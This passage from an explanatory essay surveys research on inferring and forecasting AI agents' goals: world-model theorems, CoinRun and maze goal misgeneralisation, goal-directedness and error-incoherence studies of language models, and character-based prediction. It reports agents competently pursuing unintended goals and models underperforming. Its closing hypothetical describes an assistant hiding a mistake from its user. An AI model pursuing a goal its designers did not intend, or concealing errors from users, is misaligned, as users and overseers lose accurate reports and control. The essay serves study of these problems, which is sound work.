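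When k is 60, a competent mouse will choose "more than 60", and when k is 90 it will choose "at most 90". It switches at about 75, so we can conclude that it slides right about 75 per cent of the time. A mouse known only to have at least half the best possible chance of success might pick the wrong alternative when the two were almost equally likely, but only if k was within about two of 75.

In general, if P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

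√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Steps in the longest goals, n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent can do well without knowing much about rare events.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens next. If a mouse always chooses the better direction for its next step, its choice of right over left shows that right is better, but not whether going right has a 90 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of success. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy gives no useful limits on the probabilities.

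They also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

A giant table with an entry for every goal and every history could also satisfy the theorem. We could recover the model from the table's outputs in the same way, although looking up an entry wouldn't involve using a model. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

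The theorem also covers only new goals in the same surroundings, whereas the argument for predicting from a goal requires the system to adjust when its surroundings change. Comparing their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent might therefore be good at thousands of goals in one building and still not know enough to cope if the building changed.

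### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Scott Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with parts that represent the world, evaluate outcomes and choose between them. A giant table that lists an output for every possible input could behave like an agent without having these parts. One possible reply is that whatever produced the table must have had them. Alex Altair and others have tried to turn the question into a theorem, partly by limiting the length of the program so that it can't be a table.

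Two papers from 2026 extend what we can infer about an agent's knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to recover a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that agents that do well on average at certain prediction tasks must have internal states that carry the predictive information those tasks require, including memory when the agents can't observe everything. It adds that different tasks require different structure.

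The second result comes closer to Garrabrant's question because it concerns internal states. If two histories call for different predictions, the machine must be in a different state after each, as Nerode's definition requires for the box with a lamp. But a machine that only looks things up could do this without evaluating outcomes or searching among actions.

Limiting the length of the program doesn't settle the question either, because the eight rules for noughts and crosses make a short program that plays perfectly without any search. A theorem would have to exclude such cases, perhaps by requiring the program to play many games well when given only the rules of each game. The noughts and crosses program would then fail, and a program with a separate table for every game would be too long. A short program that searches through possible moves would succeed if it had enough time, but nobody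 has proved that every short program with this ability must contain a model, an evaluation and a search.

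## Goal descriptions of trained AI agents

Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network has its complete input-output mapping and can run it on any input, but the mapping is too large to look through. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained small agents to navigate mazes from images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels, which allows more than 10^118,000 different inputs. People therefore watch a network in a few hundred or a few thousand cases, summarise its behaviour as a goal, and use that goal to predict what it will do in cases they haven't run.

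### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the game, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

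This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both fit the training record perfectly, so a forecaster who chose the first would have had no warning of the new behaviour. A forecaster who noted only that the agent always moves right would have predicted it correctly.

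In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. For comparison, they wrote a rule that moves right and sometimes jumps, whatever is on the screen, and it got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent probably did slightly better because it could avoid monsters and pits, but most of the coins it collected were in its path.

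Small variations in the coin's position during training can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often if it had been placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere.

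Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how rare the levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one can be before training produces agents with the wrong goal. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough to have the cheese off the dish in 1 per cent of levels. If only one level in a hundred separates the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most a hundredth of the available reward, so training does little to correct it.

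Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem in any level the trainer can generate, without the trainer having to guess the wrong goal in advance. The practical versions usually helped, but in a third game one did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

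### A different goal or a habit

One could also say that the CoinRun agent had only a habit of moving right and jumping over things, not a goal of reaching the end. The two descriptions would predict different behavior in a level where the agent has to make a long detour to the left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent with the goal would take the detour, while one with only the habit would get stuck.

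Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so it wasn't heading for the wall or for the coin's original location. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the agent went to the coin's original location, which doesn't fit this result. The description "move right" does fit, but it names a direction with no end point, and calling it a goal adds little to calling it a habit.

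The system's critic, which estimates future reward, fitted a different goal. It gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and those values did not change noticeably when a coin was visible. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the agents-and-devices formula, in a simple grid rather than in CoinRun. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and a 0.07 probability to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The formula can therefore distinguish competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence.

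Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, is sometimes confused with a simple failure to act competently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The agent learned a route to a goal in one fixed layout, and it gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal. The input-output description succeeded here, because the researchers could see from the tree, before testing the agent, that it would fail.

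Larger networks can't be read in this way, but researchers can look for traces of a goal inside them. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. When this network received the screen image, it handed over to the expert 11.4 per cent of the time if a coin was visible and never if there was none. When it received only the agent's internal state, it handed over 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the second network may have relied on ledges as a good enough guide to when help was useful.

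*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering whether an agent would act differently if it were going to get the coin anyway. The standard agent would still run to the end, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places would change its behaviour, which implies that it did intend to get the coin.

A maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments was trained with cheese somewhere in the 25 squares at the top right, and afterwards it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4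 per cent of the time. One of these distances was the straight line to the cheese, which affected the choice even when routes were equally long, as if the agent was attracted to cheese that looked close. The more accurate forecast therefore combined two goals, the cheese and the corner, with an input-output rule for choosing between them.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that track where the cheese is. By raising a single activation out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze, though not to every part. This agent evidently does represent one of its goals. It may differ from the CoinRun agent because the cheese moved within its corner during training, while the CoinRun agent could find the coin just by going right.

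Some trained agents also look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in an agent trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simple probes could read from the agent's internal state which squares it planned to step on and which way it planned to push the boxes. Such planning is hard to describe as a habit of reacting to the current screen.

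### Forecasting the goal from the training

Brown and Young tried to predict which object an agent would seek from its training history. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. Afterward, the researchers placed 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

These choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in the training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score and calculated choice probabilities from the scores, using the same kind of formula as McFadden did for commuters. If an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that it will pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Using scores based on three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining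 pairs.

They also found that goals from early training persist. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the rewarded object reaches a fixed value. We can see the effect by setting that value at 2, starting everything at 0, and letting all features rise equally fast:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
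| After training on the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on the red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The model predicts that this agent will prefer the red cross, although its latest rewards were for the red diamond. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its latest rewards would be wrong.

The full model lets some features rise faster than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the other models did. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted those choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

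All their agents used one type of network, and shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A forecaster can't assume that the features that mattered for one set of objects will matter for another.

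### Language models that don't do their best

Users usually tell a language model its goal in the prompt, so there is less need to guess it. But a forecaster still has to know how fully the model will pursue that goal, and a poor result may only mean that the task was too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this measure:

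goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent. One reading of an 8-centimetre block is therefore off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2 centimetres.

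Everitt and colleagues test how well the model can measure by having it estimate one block's height as a separate task. They then simulate a builder who makes the same errors but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17 and the model's average 16.5, the model scores 0.75.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, even on tasks with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Their scores were fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

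The measure assumes that a model does its best on the separate task. If the model takes too few readings there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies. The results may not hold for them.

### A useless key

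*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The model was given a grid as text and had to move to a goal square. It made an optimal move about 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, keeps the difficulty the same, and these changes made no significant difference. The goal in the prompt therefore predicts the model's moves fairly well.

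The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In those grids, three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, anyone predicting the model's behaviour needs to know about its training text as well as its goal.

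They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares. It typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at finding walls.

Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the grid reconstructed by the probe. The researchers conclude that many errors come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. Overall, the real grid predicted about 87 per cent of the model's moves correctly, compared with 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed grid.

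The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. Using the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5 per cent, but the probe became worse at predicting five or more moves in a row. The evidence that the model uses the information found by the probes is weak, because its moves changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once.

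### Fitting utilities to stated choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, much as Brown and Young scored objects in a maze. They reported that larger models made more coherent choices. A good fit would let a forecaster predict a model's choices for pairs it had not been asked about.

Critics replied that such answers can change with the wording or the order of the options. For example, a model might always pick whichever option comes first. If researchers asked it every question in both orders and averaged the answers, each option would win half the time, and the fitted utilities would all be equal. Those utilities would predict its answers no better than chance, while the input-output rule "take the first option" would predict every answer.

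Even stable answers are only evidence about what a model writes when asked to choose. The maze agents, by contrast, revealed their preferences by walking to one object and not the other. A language model might say it prefers one outcome and then act differently when it has tools and a task, so forecasting its actions requires testing them separately.

### Failing the same way or a different way each time

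A model with a fixed wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, the error in a model's average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

For example, a model that always fails a software test has an error of 1, all of it from bias. One that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its incoherence is 90 per cent. The CoinRun agent is close to the first case, because it made the same mistake whenever the coin was off its path.

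Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on a single question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

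In another experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. This is their most direct evidence about goals, because the task had a known objective and a sequence of steps towards it.

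The other tasks are less suitable. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a wrong goal. A model would have the same 90 per cent incoherence whether it pursued a harmful goal or made a careless slip in one run out of ten. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people intended. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch.

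### Predicting the character

Some people think a language model's behavior is easier to predict from its training text, its prompt and the character it is playing than from one fixed goal. A model first learns to continue text by many writers who wanted different things. Further training then makes one character, usually a helpful assistant, the default. If a user asks for a negotiation over a house, the same network writes both a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one. Neither goal belongs to the network as a whole, and the goal "continue the text plausibly" is too vague to predict what either character will say.

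This account describes the network by its inputs and outputs, as a mapping from text to text, and the character by its goals. To predict the next line, we work out which character fits the prompt and what that character would do. The findings so far support different parts of this account.

| Finding | Models tested | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Moves are as good on a rotated or mirrored grid | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | The goal in the prompt |
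| Detours to a useless key | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | Associations from the training text |
| Similar goal-directedness across tasks, with only a modest effect from encouragement | Eight models, queried in March and April 2025 | A stable disposition, in the network or in its default character |
| Errors become less consistent with longer reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 (2025) | No single fixed wrong goal |

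None of these findings rules out either account. A well-trained character could behave very consistently, and a network with a fixed goal could still make random mistakes. The models studied all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to complete long tasks. That could make a fixed goal a better description of newer models than of these.

A forecaster can get better evidence by keeping the task the same and changing the character the model plays. Suppose a model acting as a company's assistant hides a mistake from its user. The forecaster could run the same task with the model acting as an auditor, a novice and a villain in a story. If it hides the mistake in every role, it makes sense to attribute a goal to the network and expect the same behaviour under untested prompts. If only the assistant and the villain hide it, the forecaster needs to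 know which character the next prompt will elicit.
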